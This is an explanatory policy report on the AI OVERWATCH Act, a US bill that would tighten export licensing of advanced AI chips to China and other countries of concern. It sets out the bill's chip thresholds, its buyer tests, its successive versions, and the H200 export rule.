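# The AI OVERWATCH Act: which AI chips it covers and how Congress could block their export

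## What did US export rules already require, and why was the bill written?

The AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) is a bill in the US Congress that would tighten controls on exports of powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, Russia and a few other countries. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it on 18 December 2025. The bill would require an individual government license for such exports. The Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a license, and Congress could block the sale during that time. The version that Mast's committee approved in January 2026 would also require the department to deny every license for the most powerful chips.

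As of 5 December 2026, the bill was not law, but it was close to being included in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill Congress passes every year. Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just signaled his support for the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quoted Politico. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose consent the plan needed and cited a Bloomberg report that the defense package could appear within days. According to the same article, the ban on Blackwell-class chips, the Nvidia generation after the H200, would last at least 18 months.

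### How chip licensing works

An export license is the government's permission to send a particular item to a particular foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses licenses for dual-use goods, which are civilian products that also have military uses. Its main powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), as Mast introduced it, would build on these controls by adding a new section to ECRA.

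Under ECRA, a license requirement can apply to a chip long after it has left the United States, because the law covers reexports and in-country transfers as well as exports. An export is a shipment from the United States to another country. A reexport is a shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another, such as a server full of Nvidia chips going from Malaysia to China. An in-country transfer is a change in such an item's user or use within a single foreign country, such as one Chinese company selling its chips to another.

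BIS lists the items it controls on the Commerce Control List, where every entry has an Export Control Classification Number. The first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter A marks equipment and components. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them come under 4A090. The entry for 3A090 defines total processing performance (TPP), the export rules' measure of a chip's computing speed.

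In addition to requiring a license, BIS sets a review policy for each kind of application, and two of these policies matter for AI chips. Under a presumption of denial, BIS will refuse the application unless the applicant overcomes that presumption, while case-by-case review has no default outcome. BIS can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy without changing the license requirement, as it did with the H200.

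### What the chips do

Most AI chips are graphics processing units, a type of processor that Nvidia first sold for computer games. They carry out huge numbers of calculations at the same time, far more than an ordinary processor. AI companies use them to train models and to run them. During training, the chips process vast amounts of data in batches and, after each batch, adjust the billions of numbers (the "weights") that determine the model's output. Training a large model can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Running the finished model, which happens every time somebody asks it a question, is called inference.

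Computing speed matters most in training. In inference, the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it produces an answer, so memory speed is often the bottleneck. Export limits for AI chips therefore tend to cover both computation and memory, with a separate limit for each.

American companies design the leading chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. China's chipmakers trail on quality, but Khawam (2026) argues in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that quantity is an equally serious problem, because they cannot make as many advanced chips as Chinese AI companies want. US policy since 2022 has tried to keep that gap open.

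### From the H20 to the H200

The Biden administration first required licenses for advanced computing chips bound for China in 2022 (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). Nvidia later designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to fall below the export limits. By the time Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, officials were arguing over whether to block exports of the H20 too.

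The Trump administration announced a ban on H20 sales to China in April 2025 and reversed it in July. China's government then told companies not to buy the H20, citing security, though Khawam suspects that it wanted to protect its own chipmakers and hold out for something better. After meeting Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea that October, Trump said they had discussed Chinese purchases of American chips, but not Blackwell.

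On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X, both far more powerful than the H20. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the US government would receive a 25 percent fee in exchange for allowing the sales. David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, defended the change by arguing that Washington keeps leverage if Chinese AI runs on American chips, while a ban pushes buyers in China toward Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

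Mast introduced his bill ten days after that announcement, which supports Khawam's reading of the bill as Congress's answer to the new policy. Khawam writes that both parties had treated national security export controls as non-negotiable until 2025, and that the administration was now using them for trade policy. Some lawmakers had already tried another approach, the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American customers priority in buying chips, but it was dropped from the previous defense bill.

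The reversals also showed how little existing law constrained the executive branch. The H20 and the H200 changed status without a vote in Congress because ECRA leaves the choice of review policy to BIS. ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual requirement to publish draft rules for public comment. An administration can lift a restriction that its predecessor adopted, or one that it adopted itself a few months earlier. Mast's bill would move part of that decision into statute, where only another act of Congress could change it.

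### The H200 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Trump's announcement into effect on 15 January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). This H200 rule moved certain exports to China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, justified the change in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) by saying that selling the H200 under controlled conditions "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem."

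To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total DRAM bandwidth (the rate at which it exchanges data with its working memory) below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. The H200 and the MI325X qualify, but Nvidia's top Blackwell chips do not.

The easier policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), reexports, exports from abroad, transfers within China and sales to the overseas branches of Chinese companies still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company therefore faces an easier license review for a data center in Shanghai than for one in Singapore.

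To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify a series of things to BIS and back them with evidence:

- The sales will not delay any American customer's order for the exporter's advanced chips, and will not take up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for users in the United States.
- Exports of the product to China and Macau will stay within 50 percent of its US sales.
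- The chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical-weapon or biological-weapon use, and no military user or blacklisted party will get remote access to them.
- The buyer screens its own customers. The exporter must describe the screening and give BIS a list of the intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places.
- A buyer that rents the chips out as a cloud service will not pass on model weights trained on them to users missing from the application, unless BIS agrees.
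- The buyer's site has adequate physical security, which the exporter must describe.
- An independent laboratory will check every shipment before it leaves. The laboratory must have its headquarters and do the testing in the United States, and may have no financial stake in the deal. It can test a sample from each batch.

If an applicant meets all of these conditions, BIS reviews the application on its merits but can still refuse it. Otherwise, the presumption of denial applies. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

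Under the 50 percent cap, the combined computing power (TPP) of all units of a product sent to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the units shipped for use in the United States. All units of one product have the same TPP, so the cap allows one chip to go to China or Macau for every two shipped for US use. The count of US sales runs from the product's launch to the date of the application, so a chip with a long sales record, like the H200, starts with a large allowance. Khawam puts the ceiling at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, which implies US sales of about 1.8 million. That ceiling would be roughly twice the number of chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

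It is doubtful that BIS can enforce the promises about end use. Khawam cites Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, who found "significant verification challenges" in the certifications because a buyer can redirect chips once they are inside China. A laboratory in the United States can verify what a chip is before it leaves, but cannot tell who will use it a year later. Egan and Sanders also noted that the most likely buyers have documented ties to China's military. Tencent, the internet company, is on the Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies, and the U.S. government later approved it as an H200 buyer. That list is separate from BIS's definition of a military user, so the approval may not have broken the rule, but it does show how much discretion the rule gives officials.

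### The 25 percent charge

Trump imposed the payment to the US government through a proclamation separate from the H200 rule, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). He issued it on 14 January 2026 under a 1962 law that permits tariffs on national security grounds. It charges a 25 percent duty on the value of certain advanced chips when they enter the United States. Chips for American data centers are exempt, and White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes the remaining duty as a tariff on chips not intended for use in the United States.

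The import tariff reaches chips sold to China because the export rules effectively require them to pass through the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and a shipment straight from there to China would count as an export from abroad and face a presumption of denial. To qualify for the easier policy, the chips must first come to the United States, where the laboratory tests them, and the importer owes the duty when they arrive. Customs law often lets an importer claim a refund, called drawback, when goods leave the country again. The proclamation rules this out, as EY (2026) notes, so the government keeps the money.

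The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains the detour. Critics have questioned the legality of the tariff anyway.

### Where H200 sales stand

The rule permitting exports to China led to little trade. The first H200s reached China only in August 2026, more than seven months after the rule took effect. Nvidia was still forecasting no data-center revenue there, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). Sales then picked up for one quarter. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200.

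On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast for the next quarter (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). The statement came a day after the US government issued new export rules and less than two weeks after Jensen Huang stepped down as chief executive, timing that Technopolis News stresses in *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Huang has since returned to the post.

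Beijing's restrictions seem to explain much of this. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner, ByteDance, but China's government was limiting imports to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reported that several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while some 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had not cleared large-scale imports. That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's revenue of $2.4 billion, which comes to only $4,000 for each of the 600,000 chips, a small fraction of an H200's price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sold, or one of the figures is wrong.

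In early December 2026, the H200 was still eligible for case-by-case export licensing, but Nvidia was not selling it to China. If the bill became law then, it would have little immediate effect on H200 sales. It would matter more for later chips, or if Nvidia or Beijing changed its policy.

### The five versions of the bill

Mast's committee approved an amended bill on 21 January 2026, six days after the H200 rule took effect. Among other changes, the amended text added a class of chips that Commerce could never license for sale to the listed countries. A Senate bill followed in April. In June, Mast drafted an amendment to the House defense bill, and in July, Senator Jim Banks of Indiana got the measure into the Senate's version, as WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported. It was one of three chip-export measures to enter the defense bill that month. China's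 government denounced them as a threat to global supply chains, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

The bill's definitions, deadlines and bans differ between versions, so a statement about what the bill would do applies only to a specific version.

| Short name | Document | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December text | H.R. 6875 as Mast introduced it | 18 December 2025 |
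| January substitute | H.R. 6875 as the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it | 21 January 2026 |
| Senate bill | S. 4456 | April 2026 |
| June amendment | Mast's amendment to the House defense bill | June 2026 |
| Senate defense-bill text | The measure in the Senate's version of the NDAA | July 2026 |

House and Senate negotiators will write a sixth version, a compromise, into the final NDAA. They had not released it as of 4 December 2026.

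## Which chips count as "covered integrated circuits"?

The bill's license requirement and its notice to Congress apply only to "covered integrated circuits", an integrated circuit being the technical name for a chip. The technical limits are identical in the December text, the Senate bill and Mast's June amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). A chip has to meet only one of these tests:

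- BIS classifies it under 3A090 or 4A090, the control list's entries for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, or under a "related" number.
- It is "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to an item in those entries.
- Its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more.
- Its TPP is 2,400 or more and its performance density is 1.6 or more.
- Its TPP is 1,600 or more and its performance density is 3.2 or more.
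- Its memory bandwidth is at least 1,400 gigabytes per second (GB/s), its interconnect bandwidth is at least 1,100 GB/s, or the two add up to at least 1,700 GB/s.

The bill then excludes chips not meant for data centers. The Senate bill and the June amendment also exclude ordinary computer processors.

### Chips already on the control list

The classification test covers the chips that BIS already controls as AI chips. The version of 3A090 that BIS published in the Federal Register (2025) lists graphics processing units, tensor processing units, neural processors, vision processors, chips that customers can reprogram after purchase, and custom chips built for a single application.

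BIS splits these chips between two paragraphs of its control list, 3A090.a for the more powerful ones and 3A090.b for the rest. Together, the two paragraphs set the same limits as the bill's three processing tests. Repeating the limits in the bill matters because BIS can raise those on its own list whenever it likes. The bill's numbers would then stay the same until the bill's own procedure for changing them became available. The bill also fixes the formulas for TPP and density as they stood on 15 December 2025 (1 January 2026 in the Senate bill and the June amendment), so BIS could not remove a chip from the definition by measuring it differently.

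The reference to 3A090 itself has no such date. If BIS tightened the entry, the bill's license requirement would therefore probably expand with it.

The "related" numbers are needed because some AI hardware has a second function that BIS also controls. A server with encryption features, for example, can fall under 5A002, an entry for encryption products. BIS used to cover such hardware with a general phrase about any other listed item that met the limits. Its October 2023 rule in the Federal Register (2023) replaced that phrase with new paragraphs, all ending in ".z", under nine classification numbers. The bill mentions only 5A002.z and does not define "related", but those nine are the obvious candidates. Two of them cover software, which is a poor fit for the bill's phrase "an integrated circuit, computer, or other product".

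Read literally, the classification test also covers memory sold on its own. The bill refers to all of 3A090, not just paragraphs a and b, and paragraph c controls high-bandwidth memory that transfers more than 2 GB/s per square millimeter of its package. This is the stacked memory that sits next to the processor in most AI chips. Elsewhere, though, the bill calls high-bandwidth memory a subcomponent of covered chips, which suggests that its drafters did not consider memory itself a covered chip. Whether the bill covers memory sold separately could matter a lot to Chinese chipmakers, who need it for their own AI chips.

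The phrase "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" is the vaguest part of the definition. BIS could use it to cover a chip designed to fall just below the limits. But if a chip at 99 percent of a limit counts as similar, the limits lose much of their meaning, and a manufacturer cannot know in advance whether it needs a license. The bill's example, 5A002.z, suggests a narrower purpose, which is to cover AI hardware that BIS lists under another number. This reading fits better with a definition that sets such precise limits, though the wording allows either.

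### How to calculate TPP

The control list defines TPP as follows:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all processing units on the chip**

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do per second. In each one, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). AI models consist largely of such operations. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The speed on a data sheet, in TOPS or TFLOPS, therefore usually includes the 2 already, and multiplying that speed by the bit length gives the TPP.

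The bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers that the chip multiplies. AI chips can often work at 16, 8 or 4 bits, and they run faster with shorter, less precise numbers. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out this advantage. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has the same TPP, 4,800, as one that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

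To calculate TPP, BIS uses the highest speed that the manufacturer claims, even if the chip never reaches it in practice. Many AI chips can run faster by skipping some of the zeros in a model's data, a feature called sparsity. Manufacturers often advertise this higher speed, but BIS uses the speed without sparsity, which data sheets call "dense".

The H200's dense 8-bit speed is 1,979 TFLOPS, according to *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. That gives the chip a TPP of 15,832. Nvidia lists the speed as 3,958 TFLOPS, but that is with sparsity. Using that figure by mistake would give a TPP of 31,664, well above 21,000, the level at which later versions of the bill ban sales outright.

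### Why density matters

**Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters**

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and one package can hold several. The applicable area includes every logic die made with non-planar transistors, the raised kind that advanced factories use. It excludes memory, as well as logic dies made with older, flat transistors, so a designer cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

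If the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, a company could avoid it by selling more, smaller chips. Suppose Nvidia cut the H200 into five equal parts. Each would have a TPP of about 3,170, below the limit, and a buyer could wire the five together to recover most of the original computing power. The bill would still cover each part, because it would keep the H200's density of about 19. But if Nvidia cut the chip into ten, each part would have a TPP of 1,583 and would fall outside all three processing tests.

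The density tests also make it expensive to design a chip that stays within the limits. A chip with a TPP just under 2,400 needs about 750 square millimeters of logic to keep its density below 3.2. One with a TPP just under 4,800 needs about 3,000 square millimeters to stay below 1.6, nearly four times as much as the H200 uses.

### The bandwidth test

The processing tests miss chips that calculate slowly but read their memory fast, and those chips can be very good at running AI models. The US government started to control them in April 2025, when it effectively banned H20 sales by requiring a license for them. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, according to Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. Nvidia expected a $5.5 billion charge as a result, and the controls also applied to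 AMD's MI308, according to Fortune (2025).

Nvidia described the limits by reference to the H20. Intel gave its Chinese customers numbers, according to a Financial Times story summarized in The Sun Malaysia's *Intel will need license to export AI chips to Chinese clients*. The limits were 1,400 GB/s for memory, 1,100 GB/s for input and output, and 1,700 GB/s for the total. Mast's bill uses the same three numbers, so it would write into law limits that chipmakers had learned from the government and passed on to their customers.

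Oddly, the bill does not define either kind of bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security does so in the H200 rule, and these definitions would be the natural ones to borrow:

- Total DRAM bandwidth covers all the chip's working memory, whether that memory is in the same package or elsewhere on the board.
- Interconnect bandwidth is the rate at which data moves through all the chip's other connections, in both directions together. Connections to other chips in the same package do not count.

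Counting both directions, as the H200 rule's definition does, puts the B200, one of Nvidia's top Blackwell chips, above the interconnect limit. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200* lists 900 GB/s for NVLink, the connection between Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia gives 14.4 terabytes per second for a server with eight B200s, or 1,800 GB/s for each. SemiAnalysis probably counted one direction and Nvidia both, so 1,800 GB/s is the right number under the rule.

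The interconnect limit could also cover chips that do hardly any AI calculation. The same server contains two switch chips that carry data between the eight B200s, each of which must move far more than 1,100 GB/s. The bill applies the bandwidth test only to chips with at least one "digital processing unit" but does not define that term, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover a switch chip.

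### Four chips compared

The speeds of the H200 and B200 are those already discussed. The B200's TPP is 36,000 whether it is calculated from 4,500 dense TFLOPS at 8 bits or 9,000 at 4 bits. AMD lists 2,614.9 dense TFLOPS at 8 bits for the MI325X.

The H20 figures are less official. Tom's Hardware took the chip's speed and memory bandwidth from a reseller's listing, and Guru3D reported its NVLink bandwidth before anyone had confirmed the details. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists its density as 2.9, against 19.4 for the H100, the H200's predecessor. The H200's density should also be 19.4, because it has the same logic die as the H100, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. The density figures are consistent with the H20 being a slowed-down H100, since dividing each chip's TPP by its density gives a die of about 816 square millimeters.

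| | H20 | H200 | MI325X | B200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense 8-bit speed (TFLOPS) | 296 | 1,979 | 2,614.9 | 4,500 |
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 20,919 | 36,000 |
| Performance density | 2.9 | 19.4 | not needed | not needed |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 4,000 | 4,800 | 6,000 | 8,000 |
| Links to other AI chips (GB/s) | 900 | 900 | 896 | 1,800 |
| Meets a processing test? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
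| Meets the bandwidth test? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The MI325X and the B200 need no density figure because a TPP above 4,800 is enough. The H200 and the MI325X also have a PCIe connection to the rest of the computer, which adds 128 GB/s and brings their interconnect bandwidth to 1,028 and 1,024 GB/s, respectively. Both are still below the interconnect limit of 1,100 GB/s, but their memory bandwidth is several times the memory limit anyway.

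IFP writes that the H200 exceeds current TPP thresholds by almost ten times. That is correct for 1,600, the lowest TPP threshold in any of the tests, but the H200's TPP is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold.

### The H20 as a test case

The H20 fails each of the processing tests, two of them narrowly:

- **TPP of 4,800:** The H20 has 2,368, about half.
- **TPP of 2,400 and density of 1.6:** Its density is high enough, but its TPP is 32 too low. At 300 TFLOPS instead of 296, it would have met this test.
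- **TPP of 1,600 and density of 3.2:** Its TPP is high enough, but its density is only 2.9. The same performance on a die about 9 percent smaller would have been too dense.

This was deliberate. In an article on the H20 and two other chips for China, the L20 and L2, SemiAnalysis wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line on peak performance and performance density". It also found that one of the three was over 20 percent faster than the H100 at running large language models. That must be the H20, since the other two have far less memory bandwidth. So a chip with less than a sixth of the H100's TPP could beat it at one of the main uses of AI chips, which is a good reason to test bandwidth separately.

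The bandwidth test covers the H20 easily. Its 4,000 GB/s of memory bandwidth is nearly three times the limit.

Khawam, who analyzed the January substitute, was more cautious. He thought the H20 likely falls outside the processing tests and wrote that the memory-bandwidth triggers "may still capture it". With a limit of 1,400 GB/s, "may" seems too weak. The H20 would fall below that limit only if the reseller's figure were almost three times too high, or if "total DRAM bandwidth" meant something very different from what it means in the H200 rule.

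The bill would cover the H20 and some less powerful chips. A data-center AI chip with half the H20's TPP and half its memory bandwidth would still be covered, because its bandwidth of 2,000 GB/s would be above the limit. Bloomberg Law's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump’s H200 Approval* (2025) reported that the bill would cover any processor equal to the H20 or better, which makes the definition sound narrower than it is.

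Chipmakers could still sell Chinese data centers chips like the L20 and L2, which meet none of the numerical tests. The L2 has a TPP of 1,544, just below the lowest limit, and 300 GB/s of memory bandwidth. The L20 has a TPP of 1,912 and 864 GB/s of bandwidth, so it falls outside the definition if its die is larger than about 598 square millimeters. Both are much weaker than the H20 for large models. BIS could treat them as covered only by arguing that they are "substantially similar" to controlled chips.

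### Servers and other products

A product that contains a covered chip is also covered. Nvidia's server with eight B200s would need a license, just as loose B200s would. Without this provision, exporters could avoid the license requirement by shipping chips inside finished machines. Combining uncovered chips does not make a product covered, because TPP is measured for each chip separately. A server full of L2s has high total computing power, but none of its chips meets the processing tests.

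### Gaming and workstation cards

The bill excludes chips and products "not designed or marketed for use in" data centers. The most natural reading is that the exclusion applies only to products that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, so it would not cover a chip that a company designs for games but also markets for data centers.

A gaming card with a TPP of 5,000 that its maker sells only for home computers would meet the bill's TPP test, but the exclusion would exempt it, so Commerce would not have to notify Congress of a sale to China. Current export rules are stricter. BIS excludes chips that are not for data centers from 3A090 only if their TPP is below 4,800, so this card stays on the control list. The seller may be able to use one of two license exceptions, NAC or ACA, instead of applying for an individual license. The bill would leave those rules in place.

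The bill's exclusion has no performance limit, so gaming cards would stay outside the definition however powerful they become, as long as their makers do not design or market them for data centers. The definition does not depend on how buyers use the cards, even if a Chinese AI company installs thousands of them in servers. Gaming and data-center cards can also have very similar hardware. Nvidia has used its AD102 chip in both the L20, a data-center card, and the GeForce RTX 4090, a gaming card.

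Workstation cards are harder to classify. Engineers and film studios use them in powerful desktop computers, but many also work in servers. If a manufacturer recommends a card for both in its brochure, it has marketed the card for data centers and the exclusion doesn't apply.

A desktop workstation built around an H200 would be even harder to classify, because the bill doesn't specify whether a data center chip is still covered when it is sold inside a machine meant for other uses. An exporter could argue that the bill excludes the whole product, while BIS could answer that the H200 inside is still a covered chip. BIS's answer makes more sense, since otherwise anyone could ship H200s to China by putting them in desktop computers.

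Under current rules, chip factories and packaging companies must prove what a chip is for. When one of them exports an advanced logic chip, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is meant for data centers. The company can rebut this with performance figures from a chip designer that BIS accepts. It can also rebut it by showing that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors, subject to conditions on who packages the chip and where. From 2027, the limit is 35 billion for chips without high-bandwidth memory. The bill contains no such presumption, so it is unclear who would have to prove that its data-center exclusion applies.

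### Ordinary processors

The December text had no exception for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run a computer's operating system and most of its software. Data centers use large numbers of them. The Senate bill and the June amendment exclude "microprocessor microcircuits, such as central processing units", unless they are graphics processing units or similar products.

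The bandwidth test probably explains the change. A CPU calculates too slowly to compete with an AI chip, but it has to exchange data with many other devices. Each full-size PCIe connection of the latest type in these data sheets carries 128 GB/s, so nine of them total 1,152 GB/s, which exceeds the interconnect limit. A server CPU with fewer connections could still reach the combined limit of 1,700 GB/s once its memory bandwidth is added. The December text could therefore have required a license, and a 30-day wait, for server processors that nobody regards as AI chips.

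The words "or similar products" keep the exception from becoming too broad. Google's tensor processing units and Intel's Gaudi chips are not graphics processing units, but they do the same work in a data center, so a company could not exclude them by calling them microprocessors. The wording is less clear about chips that combine a CPU and a graphics processor in one package, but these would probably still be covered, either as "similar products" or as products that contain a covered chip.

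## Which buyers would need a license, and which exports would become easier?

Under the bill, whether an exporter needs a license for a covered chip depends on the buyer. The December text, the Senate bill and the June amendment all use the same test, which applies to exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The exporter needs a license if the buyer meets any one of these conditions:

- It is located in a country of concern.
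- It has its headquarters in a country of concern.
- Its ultimate parent company has its headquarters in a country of concern.

China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba are countries of concern in all three versions.

### A Chinese company's subsidiary abroad

Suppose an internet company headquartered in Beijing wants 1,000 H200s for a data center in Malaysia. It owns a holding company in Singapore, which owns the Malaysian company that places the order. The Malaysian company is located and headquartered outside China, and its immediate parent is in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is in Beijing, so the exporter needs a license. The exporter would also need one if the Singapore company bought the chips for a data center in Singapore.

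The license requirement would apply whether the chips come from Nvidia or from a Malaysian dealer who already has them in a warehouse. The dealer's sale would be an in-country transfer, which also needs a license.

The location condition covers foreign companies inside China. An American carmaker would need a license to send H200s to its own data center in Shanghai, even if it had no Chinese owners. The bill would not cover a Chinese company's data center in Virginia, because a chip that stays in the United States is not exported.

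*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, notes that BIS already applies this test, requiring a license when a buyer's headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group lists countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also still presumes denial of licenses for sales to Chinese companies' overseas branches, so the exporter in the Malaysian example would probably not get one today. The bill would prevent BIS from dropping the license requirement, and BIS would have to notify Congress before approving the sale.

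Many large Chinese internet companies have a parent registered in the Cayman Islands, but this would not exempt them, because the bill's test depends on headquarters, not registration. Other cases are harder because the bill does not define "headquartered" or "ultimate parent company". A start-up that moved its management from Beijing to Singapore could argue that it was no longer a Chinese company. BIS would have to decide whether to go by where the executives work, where most of the staff are, or what the company calls its headquarters. A joint venture with equal Chinese and Malaysian owners might have no single ultimate parent.

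The test also depends on the exporter knowing who the buyer is. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang acknowledged that smugglers bring computers containing Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reported. A smuggler who hides the real buyer already breaks the law, and a second license requirement would not make the deception easier to detect. A separate bill, the Chip Security Act, would address that problem by requiring location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips abroad.

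### The ban on general licenses

A general license lets anyone who meets its conditions carry out a type of transaction without applying for permission. In 2019, for example, BIS blacklisted Huawei but then issued a temporary general license that let companies continue some dealings with it. Without a ban on general licenses, BIS could satisfy the bill's license requirement by approving all H200 sales to China in a single notice.

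All three texts forbid BIS to issue a general license for this purpose. Senator Jim Banks' press release *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes the Senate defense-bill text as also "prohibiting blanket approvals for exports."

The ban would not limit the size of a sale. One license could still cover 100,000 chips for a single buyer, as long as the exporter applied for it and BIS told Congress the quantity and the buyer's name.

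It is less clear how the ban would affect license exceptions, the standing permissions that BIS writes into its rules. An exporter could argue that an exception is not a general license and so remains available. The question could come up in practice because NAC, one of the exceptions that some gaming cards can use, also covers certain less powerful data-center chips. The better reading is that the bill would override NAC, because BIS would have to "require a license" for every covered chip going to these buyers, and an exception removes that requirement.

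### Which countries are on the list?

The December text listed Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros" as a sixth country of concern. The entry would have lapsed once Maduro lost power. US forces captured him on 3 January 2026, about two weeks after Mast introduced the bill. The Senate bill and the June amendment leave Venezuela out.

The two later texts instead let the Secretary of State add other countries from Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo, by publishing a notice in the Federal Register. Belarus, Myanmar and Venezuela are among the countries that could be added.

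The Secretary could designate only countries that were on the D:5 list on 1 January 2026. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Malaysia and Singapore were not on it, so the Secretary could not designate them, even if large numbers of chips reached China through their territory or they were added to D:5 later.

Until the Secretary designates more countries, the bill's list will be shorter than the one BIS uses. For example, a Belarusian company buying H200s would need a license under BIS's rules, but BIS could grant it without notifying Congress.

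### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would also make some exports easier. A "trusted United States person", which in practice means an approved American company, could send its own covered chips to many countries without the licenses that two sections of BIS's rules require:

- **Section 742.6** requires a license for AI chips that go to certain countries or to companies based in them.
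- **Section 744.23** requires a license when the exporter knows that an item is for certain uses, such as supercomputers or advanced chip production in China.

BIS's other rules would continue to apply, including its blacklist and its controls on military users.

To qualify, the chips must remain owned and controlled by the trusted company or one of its subsidiaries while they are in operation. The December text allows them to go to any country that is not a country of concern, which would have included Belarus. The Senate bill and the June amendment closed this gap by excluding Hong Kong, Macau and every country in D:5. For this exemption, both texts refer to D:5 without fixing a date, so the exemption would stop covering any country that BIS later added to the group.

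Commerce would write the standards for becoming a trusted company, but the bill lists what they must include:

- **Security:** The company needs reasonable standards for physical security, cybersecurity, remote access, and the repair and disposal of chips.
- **Location:** It may not transfer or install a majority of its total computing power outside the United States.
- **Ownership:** Owners from countries of concern may hold no more than 10 percent of the company.
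- **Customers:** It must have "robust know-your-customer standards", which means checking who its customers are. The Senate bill and the June amendment added this condition.
- **Suppliers:** The standards must include a preference for chips and components from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking.
- **Checks:** The company must pass an audit or provide an attestation every year. This applies to every condition except the one on suppliers.

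The location condition is based on total TPP, not the number of chips. A company with 100,000 B200s in the United States has 3.6 billion TPP there, so it could install another 100,000 B200s abroad, or about 227,000 H200s. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced, would also have made approved American companies keep at least half of their AI computing power at home. It would have capped the share they could put in any one country outside a group of close allies. The bill has no such cap, so a company could put all the computing power it is allowed to install abroad in a single Gulf state.

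The ownership condition became stricter. In the December text, no single entity from a country of concern could hold more than 10 percent, so a company with three Chinese investors holding 8 percent each would have met the condition. The later texts set an "aggregate" limit of 10 percent, so the same company would fail because the three investors together hold 24 percent.

The rule still allows owners from other countries. Because ECRA treats any company organized under US law as a United States person, an American subsidiary of an Emirati or Saudi company could apply unless Commerce's standards excluded it.

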